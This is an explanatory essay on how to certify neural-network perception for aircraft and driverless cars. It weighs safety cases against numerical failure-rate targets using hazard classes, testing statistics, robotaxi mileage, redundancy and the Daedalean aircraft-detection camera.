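# Can a safety argument replace a numerical failure-rate target for machine perception in broad domains?

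## The question and the terms it uses

Machine perception is software that turns sensor data into statements about what is present and where. Most of it now consists of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers are putting such software into aircraft, cars and other machines in which a missed object can kill, and they and their regulators need a way to decide when it is safe enough. For safety-critical functions, engineers customarily require dangerous failures to be rarer than a stated rate. For perception in open surroundings such as city streets, nobody has shown how to demonstrate such a rate before the system goes into service, and developers offer a structured argument, called a safety case, instead. Whether a safety case can replace the numerical target depends on where the system operates and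 on what "replace" means.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes software that searches images from a camera on the nose of a small aircraft for other aircraft and shows the pilot where they are. The system was the subject of a joint project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean. Its operating conditions fit in a short table. It works in flight, in weather clear enough to fly by sight, in four classes of airspace, at least 300 feet above the ground, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset. It sorts what it finds into a few categories such as fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft and drones. It supplements the traffic-warning equipment already on board, and in the version that only advises, the pilot still looks out of the window. Even the list of categories is not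 firmly bounded, since the company's product also looks for birds, gliders and parachutes, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots.

A driverless car in a city centre needs far more from its cameras. The software must find pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, as well as a child half hidden by a parked van, a worker directing traffic by hand or a mattress that fell off a lorry. It must do this at night, in rain and against a low sun, with no driver to correct its misses. Nobody can list everything that matters on that street. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a week-long seminar where safety engineers and researchers from aviation, the car industry and machine learning agreed that "unknown unknowns" will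 always be unavoidable for autonomous systems in the real world. They noted that conventional safety functions in a factory can contain the risk from a learned component underneath them, but that this solution does not adapt easily to more open environments.

### Perception tasks and operational domains

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a perception task as a function *T*: *X* → *Y* that assigns the correct output to every possible input. A component *C* that performs the task is another function from *X* to *Y*, built to approximate *T*. A misperception occurs whenever *C*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*). For a car's camera, *X* contains images and *Y* contains sets of boxes drawn around objects, so a component that returns no box for an image of one cyclist has misperceived.

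Nobody can write *T* down, because a rule separating images of pedestrians from all other images would have to cover every posture, type of clothing, partial view and kind of light. Salay and colleagues note that this difficulty is why developers prefer machine learning for such tasks. Engineers can write requirements about meaning ("detect every pedestrian"), but the network's output depends on features of the pixels. Troubitsyna and colleagues suspect that for many complex systems, only repeated validation and refinement can close this "semantic gap".

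*C* has a different problem. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes conventional certification as linking each requirement to specific lines of code and checking that no extraneous code is present. But a trained network's behaviour depends at least as much on its parameters as on its code. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that training adjusts millions of these parameters, too many for a person to trace how they affect the output.

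A radar emits its own energy, and engineers understand its physics well enough to model every step by which it detects an aircraft. They have no such model for a camera that relies on a neural network. The seminar participants wrote that the field still lacks a theory of how learned models operate that engineers could use to decide what to test and control. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) traces the shortcomings of aviation's existing software standards to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. Without such a theory, safety arguments for learned components depend heavily on testing, and participants in one of the seminar's sessions said that engineers currently rely on test evidence alone.

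What a test can establish depends on the operational domain, which engineers often call the "operational design domain". This is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work: place, weather, light, speed and the objects it may meet. The aircraft camera's domain, for example, includes daylight, clear weather and a minimum height of 300 feet. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) reports that developers of self-driving cars describe the domain by starting from scenarios, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic. It proposes that aviation start from the data instead, with explicit parameters and a classification of the inputs that the system can encounter.

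A domain is narrow if engineers can list and sample its relevant conditions and objects, as they more or less can for other aircraft in a daytime sky. It is broad if they cannot complete the list, as on a city street. The difference is one of degree, and a dry motorway with no pedestrians falls somewhere between. A developer can narrow a domain by keeping the car off certain roads or parking it when it rains, but this helps only if the boundary is clear and the system can detect when it has crossed it. The seminar participants called the lack of specification and consistency in the car industry's operational domains a critical issue, so a promise of safety "within the operational domain" may offer less assurance than it appears to.

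### Numbers and arguments

A numerical safety target is a maximum rate or probability of dangerous failure, such as one dangerous failure in ten million hours of operation, together with a requirement to show that the system does not exceed it. Engineers derive the maximum from the harm that a failure could do. The requirement matters as much as the number, because a system may well be that safe without anyone being able to know it.

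It also matters which failures the number counts. A detector that misses a vehicle far ahead often does no harm, but missing one close to the car may cause a crash. Salay and colleagues illustrate the gap between component performance and vehicle safety with sample claims from an earlier safety-case template. One claim is that the whole vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. Another is that YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how to get from the second figure to the first. For this reason, the seminar participants called a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction, since a component has only performance and safety belongs to the whole system.

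A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its main parts are claims, the reasoning that connects them and the evidence that supports them. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's guidance, quotes the British defence standard on safety management, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The operator of a driverless shuttle might, for example, argue that the vehicle is safe on one fixed route at walking pace, and support this with an analysis of the hazards on the route, test records and the design of the emergency brake.

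Under this definition, a safety case may have a numerical target as its top claim, as the template of Salay and colleagues does. Its top claim sets a bound on *P*<sub>*C*</sub>(MCrash), the probability that the vehicle reaches a crash state because component *C* misperceived something, assuming the rest of the system operates as designed. The argument then mathematically divides this bound into smaller ones for particular hazards and patterns of error, until it reaches rates that a test can estimate. Such an argument keeps the numerical target and links it to measured rates. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) also places a quantitative target inside an assurance case (the wider term for arguments of this form), alongside a second line of argument that developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.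 The paper observes that existing arguments for the quantitative target rest mainly on statistical testing and treat other considerations only qualitatively, if at all.

The dispute is about cases in which tests alone can't show that a system meets the numerical target and other support is needed, so it is seldom a choice between a safety argument and a number.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

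People who propose replacing a numerical target with a safety case can mean at least three things. A pedestrian detector in a driverless car illustrates how much these meanings differ. Salay and colleagues cite two requirements from earlier work on such a detector: the car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and the detector shall determine the position of pedestrians to within 50 cm. Neither sets an allowed failure rate, and a learned detector will sometimes fail. Suppose the regulator would ordinarily allow at most one dangerous miss in ten million hours. The developer's claim could then take any of these forms (the figures are only illustrations).

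| What happens to the failure rate | How the claim about the detector reads |
|---|---|
| Tests demonstrate it, so there is no substitution | "Tests that represent this city's streets show, with 95% confidence, at most one dangerous miss in ten million hours." |
| (a) The developer states no rate | "We have identified the conditions in which the detector could miss a pedestrian and have an effective countermeasure for each. It is acceptably safe for this car in this city." |
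| (b) The rate remains the goal, and judgement supports part of it | "The detector causes at most one dangerous miss in ten million hours. Tests alone support one in a hundred thousand; our assessment of the simulations and the backup sensors supports the remaining factor of a hundred." |
| (c) Another criterion takes the place of the absolute rate | "On these streets the car endangers pedestrians no more than a competent and careful driver would." Or: "Any further reduction in missed pedestrians would cost grossly more than it gained." |

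A regulator could accept one of these claims and reject the others without contradiction, because they fail in different ways.

If the developer states no rate, a single overlooked condition, such as a pedestrian in a costume that no one thought to test, is enough to defeat the claim. The more awkward problem is that the claim gives no measure of the remaining risk. Two detectors, one of which misses ten times as many pedestrians as the other, could come with almost the same argument, and whether the claim held for either would depend on how the reader understood "effective" and "acceptably". The advantage is that the developer asserts nothing that the evidence cannot support. Troubitsyna and colleagues write that uncertainty about the risk might make it impractical to predict the safety of an automated driving system from quantitative evidence alone before deployment. This gives the position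 only limited support, because it leaves room for a rate that rests partly on other grounds.

That is the arrangement under (b), where the target stays just as strict and only the support for it changes. Any mistake in the judgement makes the number wrong too. If the backup sensors fail in the same fog as the camera, the factor of a hundred may be a factor of two. The seminar participants discussed one proposal of this type, which treats the claims of a strong safety case as a starting probability and revises it as monitoring data arrive from vehicles on the road. Most of those data come after deployment, so on the first day the support for the target depends almost entirely on the judgement.

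Under (c), the answer depends largely on how one reads the criterion, and lawmakers have recently favoured this form. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first such international regulation and says it is built around a safety case. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises the standard as requiring the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Another law firm's analysis, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft approved in January prescribed no single "bright-line performance metric".

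The human-driver criterion can be read as a comparison of accident rates or of conduct. If it compares accident rates, the developer still has the original problem of demonstrating a rate, now with the human rate as the target. If it compares conduct, the test is whether a careful driver in the same situation would have, for example, seen the pedestrian and stopped. Engineers can test that situation by situation, without a rate, but they need some assurance that they have tested the situations that matter. Troubitsyna and colleagues question whether anyone can build a complete model of the reference driver for use before deployment, and they note that without a standard set of scenarios it is hard to tell which ones are missing.

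The other criterion in the table, that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires the developer to take every safety measure whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit, without any comparison with people. A detector can meet this criterion and still be too dangerous for the street if the best technology anyone can reasonably buy is poor. Safety engineers therefore apply ALARP only below an upper limit of tolerable risk, and for a pedestrian detector that limit may itself be a failure rate.

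## What a numerical target means and how much evidence it needs

### From a hazard class to a permitted rate

Aviation defines numerical failure-rate targets in unusual detail. Engineers list the ways an aircraft function, such as warning the pilot of nearby traffic, can fail. They assign each failure a hazard class based on its worst credible effect, and the class determines the permitted rate. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a Politecnico di Torino thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, gives the European figures for large helicopters, which are the same as those for large aeroplanes.

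| Hazard class | Typical effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ | 1,000 hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, non-fatal injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | A small number of deaths or severe injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |

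EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes derives the figure for catastrophic failures from a rough calculation. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by failures of the aircraft's own systems. New designs should do no worse, so regulators limited all systems together to 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed that an aeroplane has around a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, an admittedly arbitrary number, and limited each to an equal share, 10⁻⁹. American guidance for the smallest single-engine aeroplanes accepts catastrophic failures at up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the figure for an airliner.

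The hazard class of a failure depends on how the system is used, so the same software can have very different targets. Cima and colleagues classified the failures of their aircraft-detecting camera both for a piloted aircraft, where the system only advises the pilot, and for one that flies itself.

| Failure of the camera system | Pilot on board | No pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Detection stops and the system reports it | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course |
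| Detection stops unreported, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection stops unreported, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

On the scale for large aircraft, the target for an unreported loss is a hundred times stricter without a pilot. The milder ratings also depend on pilots looking out of the window as carefully as they did before they had the camera. If pilots come to rely on the camera, the hazard class is too low and the permitted rate too high.

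Engineers then divide the permitted rate among the parts of the system, often with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the faults that could cause it. If any one of several faults can cause the event, its probability is approximately the sum of the fault probabilities, as long as these are small. If several faults must occur together, the event's probability is the product of theirs, provided that the faults are independent.

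For a pilot's aid, the target for the unreported loss with another aircraft on a collision course is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The other figures in this example are invented. If such an aircraft appears once in a hundred flight hours, the system may fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. If faults in the camera and the computer use up a fifth of that allowance, the neural network may miss at most one aircraft in 125,000 encounters. Anyone who relies on this figure must also defend the assumed traffic rate, because if conflicts are ten times as frequent, the network's miss rate must be ten times lower. The public version of Cima and colleagues' report omits the camera's fault tree for confidentiality, so outsiders can't see what share of the allowance the network received.

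The procedure works well for electronic hardware, because manufacturers can measure how often identical parts break and combine the results. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, engineers can calculate that both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, without testing them for that long. Conventional software doesn't wear out or break at random, so aviation standards prescribe how rigorously its developers must work instead of assigning it a failure rate.

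A trained network fits neither description. It is software, but it is wrong on a measurable share of its inputs, and chance largely determines which inputs it receives. Dalla Corte sketches how to calculate an hourly failure rate for it, but warns that targets meant for hardware may not be adequate for AI.

### From wrong outputs to failures per hour

A test on images gives an error rate per image, whereas the target is a rate per hour. Dalla Corte starts from *p*, the share of test inputs on which the network's error exceeds a limit that engineers consider safe. He designed this measure for networks that estimate a quantity, such as a change in an aircraft's trajectory, and he doubts that it suits networks that draw boxes around objects. But the conversion to a rate per hour works for any output that can be counted as right or wrong. For *p* to equal the probability of a failure in service,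 he has to assume that the test data are complete and representative, that their labels are accurate, that the operating conditions don't change over time, and that exceeding the limit is a failure.

A network that produces *f* outputs a second produces *N* = 3,600 × *f* in an hour. The hourly failure probability *F* then depends on what it takes to cause danger:

- If one wrong output is enough, *F* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.
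- If it takes *k* wrong outputs in a row, *F* = (*N*/*k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.
- If it takes at least *m* wrong outputs within a time window, *F* ≈ *N* × *P*(*X* ≥ *m*), where *X* is the number of wrong outputs in one window and follows the binomial distribution.

Consider a detector that gives five outputs a second, 5% of them wrong. This is about the error rate Dalla Corte allows for a network whose failure would be major. He proposes limits of 10%, 5%, 3% and 1% per input for the four classes of failure, from minor to catastrophic, less a margin for unseen data, and calls them "quite ambitious" for the current state of the art. These limits apply to the network alone, and he expects monitors, fallback functions and human oversight to reduce the risk further. The detector produces 18,000 outputs an hour, 900 of them wrong. If a single wrong output were dangerous, the vehicle would be in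 danger every four seconds on average. But the tracking software behind a detector bridges short gaps, so suppose that danger arises only after ten wrong outputs in a row, which takes two seconds.

Such a run starts with a correct output followed by ten wrong ones. If errors are independent, the expected number of runs is

18,000 × 0.95 × 0.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Dalla Corte's formula gives a tenth of this, 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, because it divides the hour into 1,800 separate blocks of ten outputs and doesn't count runs that span two blocks. With either figure, a network that is wrong one time in twenty seems to come close to the target for a catastrophic failure or even meet it.

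The rate depends heavily on the definition of danger. If ten wrong outputs among any twenty count as dangerous, the formula for a time window gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, roughly a hundred thousand times as high. This somewhat overestimates the rate because the windows overlap. Dalla Corte leaves the choice between such definitions to engineering judgement.

Independence matters even more. Suppose the detector is still wrong 5% of the time, but after one wrong output the next is also wrong with probability 0.9. The 900 wrong outputs an hour now come in bursts averaging ten outputs, so there are 90 bursts an hour. A burst lasts at least ten outputs if it continues nine times, which has probability 0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.39. The expected number of dangerous runs is therefore 90 × 0.39, or about 35 per hour.

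Both detectors would score 95% on a test with unrelated images, yet one produces dangerous runs about twenty billion times as often as the other. The probability that an error continues into the next output would have to be under about 13% to keep the rate of dangerous runs below even 10⁻⁵ per hour, the target for a major failure.

There is good reason to expect errors to cluster, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical. Cima and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, a peculiarity of one image causes the error, and changing a single pixel might correct it. The next image then carries no extra risk. In the second, the aircraft is flying in conditions for which the network had little training data, or in which the task is inherently harder, so the errors continue from one image to the next. One of their photographs contains a helicopter that occupies a single pixel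 out of twelve million. A fifth of a second later, it would probably still occupy only about one. On a street, a low sun or a parked van in front of a child can likewise cause errors for several seconds. Tracking software offers limited protection against such errors, because the usual filtering methods assume that errors at different moments are uncorrelated.

Engineers can measure how strongly errors cluster. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a joint project of Daedalean and the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a camera system that guides small aircraft to the runway. The safety assessment includes the autocorrelation time of the network's errors, which indicates how long errors stay related. In the invented example with bursts, the autocorrelation time is 18 outputs, so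 the 18,000 images from an hour of driving give only as much information about the error rate as 1,000 unrelated images would. Such a measurement applies only to the recorded conditions, and clusters may be much longer in fog if the recordings include none.

### How much testing a rate needs

Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that a system with this rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure. Setting e<sup>−λ*T*</sup> = 0.05 gives

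*T* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running day and night | 1,000 systems running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These are minimum figures. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, and two failures raise it to 6.3/λ. A good system can also fail by bad luck. One that is twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of completing the failure-free period, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. The developer therefore needs a system far safer than the target to have a reasonable chance of showing that it meets the target. The test conditions must also resemble those in service, because thirty million hours on dry motorways are weak evidence about a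 city centre in the rain.

The same rule applies to landings or encounters. Balduzzi and colleagues tested their landing system in flight on eighteen approaches. Even if all of them had been flawless, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about 15% of approaches. Flight tests on this scale can show how a system behaves and where it has trouble, but demonstrating a failure rate low enough to be useful takes at least thousands of approaches.

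The 3/λ rule assumes a test without failures. That suits collisions, but a network often makes errors on single images, so engineers also need to know how far the measured error rate may be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability of a large difference, whatever the true rate is. For *n* independent samples, the probability that the two rates differ by ε or more is at most 2e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>. Dalla Corte requires that the probability of exceeding the margin be at most 10⁻⁴, but doesn't specify how to calculate the margin. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one percentage point requires about 50,000 images, which a developer can easily collect.

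A margin of 10⁻⁵ takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ images, because the number grows with the inverse square of the margin. At five images a second, that is more than three hundred years of continuous recording, even if consecutive images were independent. Sharper inequalities for rare events need far fewer images. An error-free test would need only about 920,000 to show a rate below 10⁻⁵ at the same level of confidence, but a network that is wrong on one image in twenty would fail it. Tests on images can support a claim such as "between 4% and 6% of outputs are wrong". Deriving a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour from such a claim requires assumptions about how the errors cluster and which of them are dangerous.

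The guarantee is also only an average. Learning assurance is EASA's name for the planned activities meant to show that a trained model performs as required on unseen data. It can establish that the expected error is below the measured error plus a margin. Cima and colleagues point out that this bound holds over the operational domain as a whole and can hide weak performance in some regions of it. For example, if night images make up 1% of the data, a network that is wrong on 60% of them and 4.4% of all others still meets an overall error limit of 5%.

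For this reason Dalla Corte adds a local limit. Before choosing a model, developers divide the operational domain into bins, for example by time of day and visibility. If a failure would be major, the network may be wrong on at most 7.5% of inputs in the bins where it does worst. If it exceeds this limit, the developers must return to training or exclude those conditions from the domain.

This is a sensible check, but he leaves out the margin for unseen data, partly because collecting more images of rare conditions would make the dataset less representative. The omission matters because the bins are small. With 200 images in a bin, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 16 percentage points at his significance level, which is twice the limit. Developers could collect a separate set of images for each difficult condition and leave the representative dataset as it is.

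Long before neural networks entered aircraft, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing to the failure rates required of life-critical software would take far too long. They then considered alternatives. One was to correct faults as they appear and extrapolate from the growing intervals between failures, but they found that the models for doing this also need too much testing. Another was to run several separately written programs in parallel. Calculating the combined failure rate then depends on the programs failing independently, and they argued that no feasible experiment could confirm this at such low rates.

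Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), showing how little a failure-free test proves. Suppose that, before the test, an engineer considers every failure rate equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. Any greater confidence must come from something other than the test, such as knowledge of the design. That confidence can be legitimate, but it needs its own justification.

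Both papers concern conventional software. Their statistics don't depend on how anyone produced the program, however, so they apply equally to a trained network.

### What robotaxi mileage can support

Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers, who cause few deaths per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/λ rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would mean testing until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or four hundred years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate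 safety by test driving before putting the cars on sale.

Since then, robotaxis have covered distances that seemed out of reach for a test fleet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. At junctions, the driverless cars had 96% fewer crashes with other vehicles that led to a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers work for Waymo, but the paper passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. On its website, Waymo later extended the comparison to 127 million miles driven by the end of September 2025 and reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

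Whether this is a lot of evidence depends on the rate being claimed. The table gives the event-free distance needed to support each claim at 95% confidence. The distances for the two hourly rates are based on an average speed of 20 miles an hour.

| Claim | Miles without an event |
|---|---|
| Injuries are rarer than with human drivers (77 per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's data) | 3.9 million |
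| Deaths are rarer than with human drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million |
| A given dangerous failure occurs less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour | 600 million |
| A given dangerous failure occurs less than 10⁻⁹ times per hour | 60 billion |

The mileage to September 2025 is more than enough for injury crashes. The cars do have such crashes, but they are frequent enough that researchers can compare rates with some precision. The mileage is not enough for deaths, since 127 million miles without one would only show a rate below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate. At 20 miles an hour, that distance takes just over six million hours, enough to show a rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for an event that never occurred. The total has grown since then, and a large fleet could gather enough evidence for 10⁻⁷ per hour within years, but no fleet now on the road could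 gather enough for 10⁻⁹.

The crash statistics reflect the vehicle's brakes, its maps and the mistakes of other drivers as well as its perception. Since most misses do no harm, a detector could become much worse before the crash rate rose noticeably. Developers can search their recordings for dangerous misses that ended harmlessly, which are easier to count because they are far more frequent than crashes. They then have to justify their estimate of how many such misses correspond to one crash.

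Waymo collected these miles by carrying passengers on public roads. The record can therefore justify keeping the cars in service or expanding the fleet in similar cities, but it could not have supported the decision to launch the service.

### Redundancy

If one sensor fails too often, engineers add another. Suppose a camera and a radar run separate software and each miss a dangerous object in one encounter out of 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million encounters, a probability of 10⁻⁸. Developers could then demonstrate 10⁻⁴ for each sensor with about 30,000 encounters and multiply the two rates to get 10⁻⁸, as aviation does with hardware.

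But suppose that 1% of the misses have a cause that affects both sensors, such as a heavy downpour. The probability that both miss the object is then at least 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁸ we got by multiplying the two miss rates. A third sensor affected by the same downpour doesn't lower that probability any further. Redundancy still makes the system a hundred times safer than either sensor alone, which no other measure discussed here is likely to match.

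It is also hard to show that the shared causes amount to only 1%. The developers would need about 300 objects that the camera missed and the radar detected, and no joint misses. At one camera miss in 10,000, that takes three million encounters with dangerous objects. Showing 10⁻⁸ directly would take 300 million. Independence can reduce the testing needed only if the developers have a reason other than testing to believe in it, such as the two sensors relying on different physics.

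In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a conventional program fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions separately and ran each one on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult.

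Networks trained on similar images probably also find the same cases difficult. Dalla Corte calculates that if three networks are each wrong 5% of the time and err independently, their majority vote would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. He adds that this may be optimistic if the networks are highly correlated. EASA has proposed guidance for machine learning under which applicants who duplicate a function to make it more reliable should take particular care to verify the improvement, for instance by checking that the errors are uncorrelated.

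*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system, studied for the FAA, that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The system has one camera on the nose and one on each wing. This protects against a broken camera or a dirty lens, but much less against a faded centreline or a sheet of water on the runway, because all three cameras look at the same surface.

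The second channel may also serve as a monitor that switches to a safe fallback when the first fails. Cima and colleagues object that recognising danger can be as hard as the original task. A monitor that reliably detected every aircraft the camera had missed would itself be the better detector, and engineers would do well to build its capabilities into the main system. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's failures, not make them less frequent, and the vehicle would still need a safe response. Stopping a car on a motorway may be more dangerous than driving on, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

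### Simulation and accelerated testing

Most hours on the road are uneventful, so developers try to test only the difficult moments. In accelerated testing, they simulate dangerous situations much more often than they occur in reality, then weight the results by how often each situation really occurs. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated road users to behave dangerously at critical moments, and reported that this made the evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. A speedup of 100,000 would reduce the thirty million hours needed for a target of 10⁻⁷ to three hundred.

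The time needed for testing is then no longer the main obstacle, but the result is accurate only if the weights and the simulator are. Suppose the developers believe that a child runs out from between parked cars once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the detector misses the child in one out of 1,000 simulations of this scene. They would calculate that this situation adds 10⁻⁶ per hour to the failure rate. If children actually run out three times as often, it adds 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the detector also misses real children three times as often as simulated ones, it adds 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is almost all of a 10⁻⁵ target that the system seemed to meet comfortably. Only data from real streets can reveal these mistakes, and such data are scarce for rare situations.

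This problem is worse for perception than for driving behaviour. Feng and colleagues varied what other road users do, which a simulator can represent by positions and speeds. For a camera, the simulator must produce images on which the network makes the same errors as on real ones, and nobody knows in advance which details of an image affect those errors. Developers can compare the network's errors on matching pairs of real and simulated scenes, and if they agree well, the simulation deserves some weight, but the comparison covers only scenes that have a real version. A situation that nobody thought to simulate contributes nothing to the calculated rate, however often it occurs on the road.

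### Evidence after a software update

A long record without failures applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Retraining can change parameters throughout a network, so the new version is a different function and may fail on images that the old one handled correctly. Even without retraining, engineers often compress a network to run on the vehicle's computer, by removing some of its connections or storing its parameters less precisely. Tests done before compression are evidence about a slightly different network, so engineers have to check afterwards that the compressed one still performs as well.

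Frequent updates therefore limit the rate that anyone can demonstrate. If 1,000 cars run day and night and receive a new version every two months, each version accumulates about 1.5 million hours. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the data support a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The fleet could run this way for decades without demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for any single version.

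Discarding the whole record with each update would be excessive. Developers can run the new version on recorded scenes, especially those where the old one had trouble, and check whether it does worse on any of them. If it doesn't, and the change was small, most people would give the earlier hours some weight in forming a prior belief about the new version. The statistics of failure-free operation don't determine how much weight, because they assume that the system stayed the same. A developer could keep the software unchanged to protect its record, but known faults would then remain in the cars, and the streets would still change as new kinds of vehicles appeared.

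## Visual traffic detection in aviation and what it has shown

Daedalean's traffic detector is one of the best-documented attempts to certify a neural network for a safety-critical task. It has to work in only a short list of conditions, Daedalean has published much of its reasoning, and two regulators have been auditing the product. If any learned perception system could meet a numerical failure-rate target through testing alone, this one would be a good candidate.

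### From the camera image to the cockpit display

Electronic traffic-warning equipment depends largely on signals from other aircraft, so it can't warn a pilot about a bird or a glider that transmits nothing. The detector finds such objects with a camera. Cima and colleagues describe a version with a single camera on the nose, which takes colour images of 4,290 by 2,800 pixels. Conventional software masks any part of the image that shows the aircraft itself, adjusts the colour values to a standard average and spread, and cuts the image into at least 54 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The tiles are needed because memory limits how much the network can process at once, and shrinking the image instead would lose distant aircraft that are only a few pixels wide.

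The network examines each tile separately. For every object it finds, it returns a box around the object, a category and a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, it might assign 0.9 to "fixed-wing aircraft", 0.05 to "rotorcraft" and 0.05 to "no object". The developers set the minimum confidence for a detection. Lowering this threshold finds more aircraft but also produces more false alarms.

These confidences often can't be read as probabilities, because modern networks are often poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated network is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. Cima and colleagues advise developers to check calibration with particular care if later stages use the confidences. Developers can correct the values by rescaling them on separate data, but the correction is only reliable for images that resemble those data.

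The network processes each image separately, so conventional tracking software links its detections over time. The software first subtracts the aircraft's own movement. A new detection starts a tentative track, which the pilot doesn't see until further detections confirm it. If the network then misses the object for a few images, the software extrapolates the object's path, and it deletes the track if no new detections follow. Waiting for confirmation removes many brief false alarms but delays the warning. The engineers used conventional software for tracking, rather than a trained network, to make the safety analysis easier.

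About once a second, the system sends the confirmed tracks to the aircraft's existing traffic system, with an estimated position, size and time to collision for each. The cockpit display uses different symbols for these tracks than for traffic found electronically. It can also show a small picture of the detected object, which makes many false alarms easy to recognise. When the system misses an aircraft, the pilot has no picture to check because the display shows nothing. Cima and colleagues note that it is harder to explain why a network didn't detect something than why it did, although a miss may be the more critical failure.

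### What the operating limits cover

The operating limits include airspace classes D to G, where air traffic control doesn't separate aircraft flying by sight from other traffic, so pilots depend on seeing each other. The limits also require daylight, a minimum height, a nose angle within 30 degrees of the horizon, and a bank angle of no more than 60 degrees. The specified field of view is 220 degrees wide and 66 degrees high, which leaves 140 degrees behind the aircraft uncovered.

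Software can check most of these limits in flight, because the aircraft's instruments already measure height and attitude, and the software can calculate the sun's position from the time and the aircraft's location. The system automatically suppresses its output below 300 feet.

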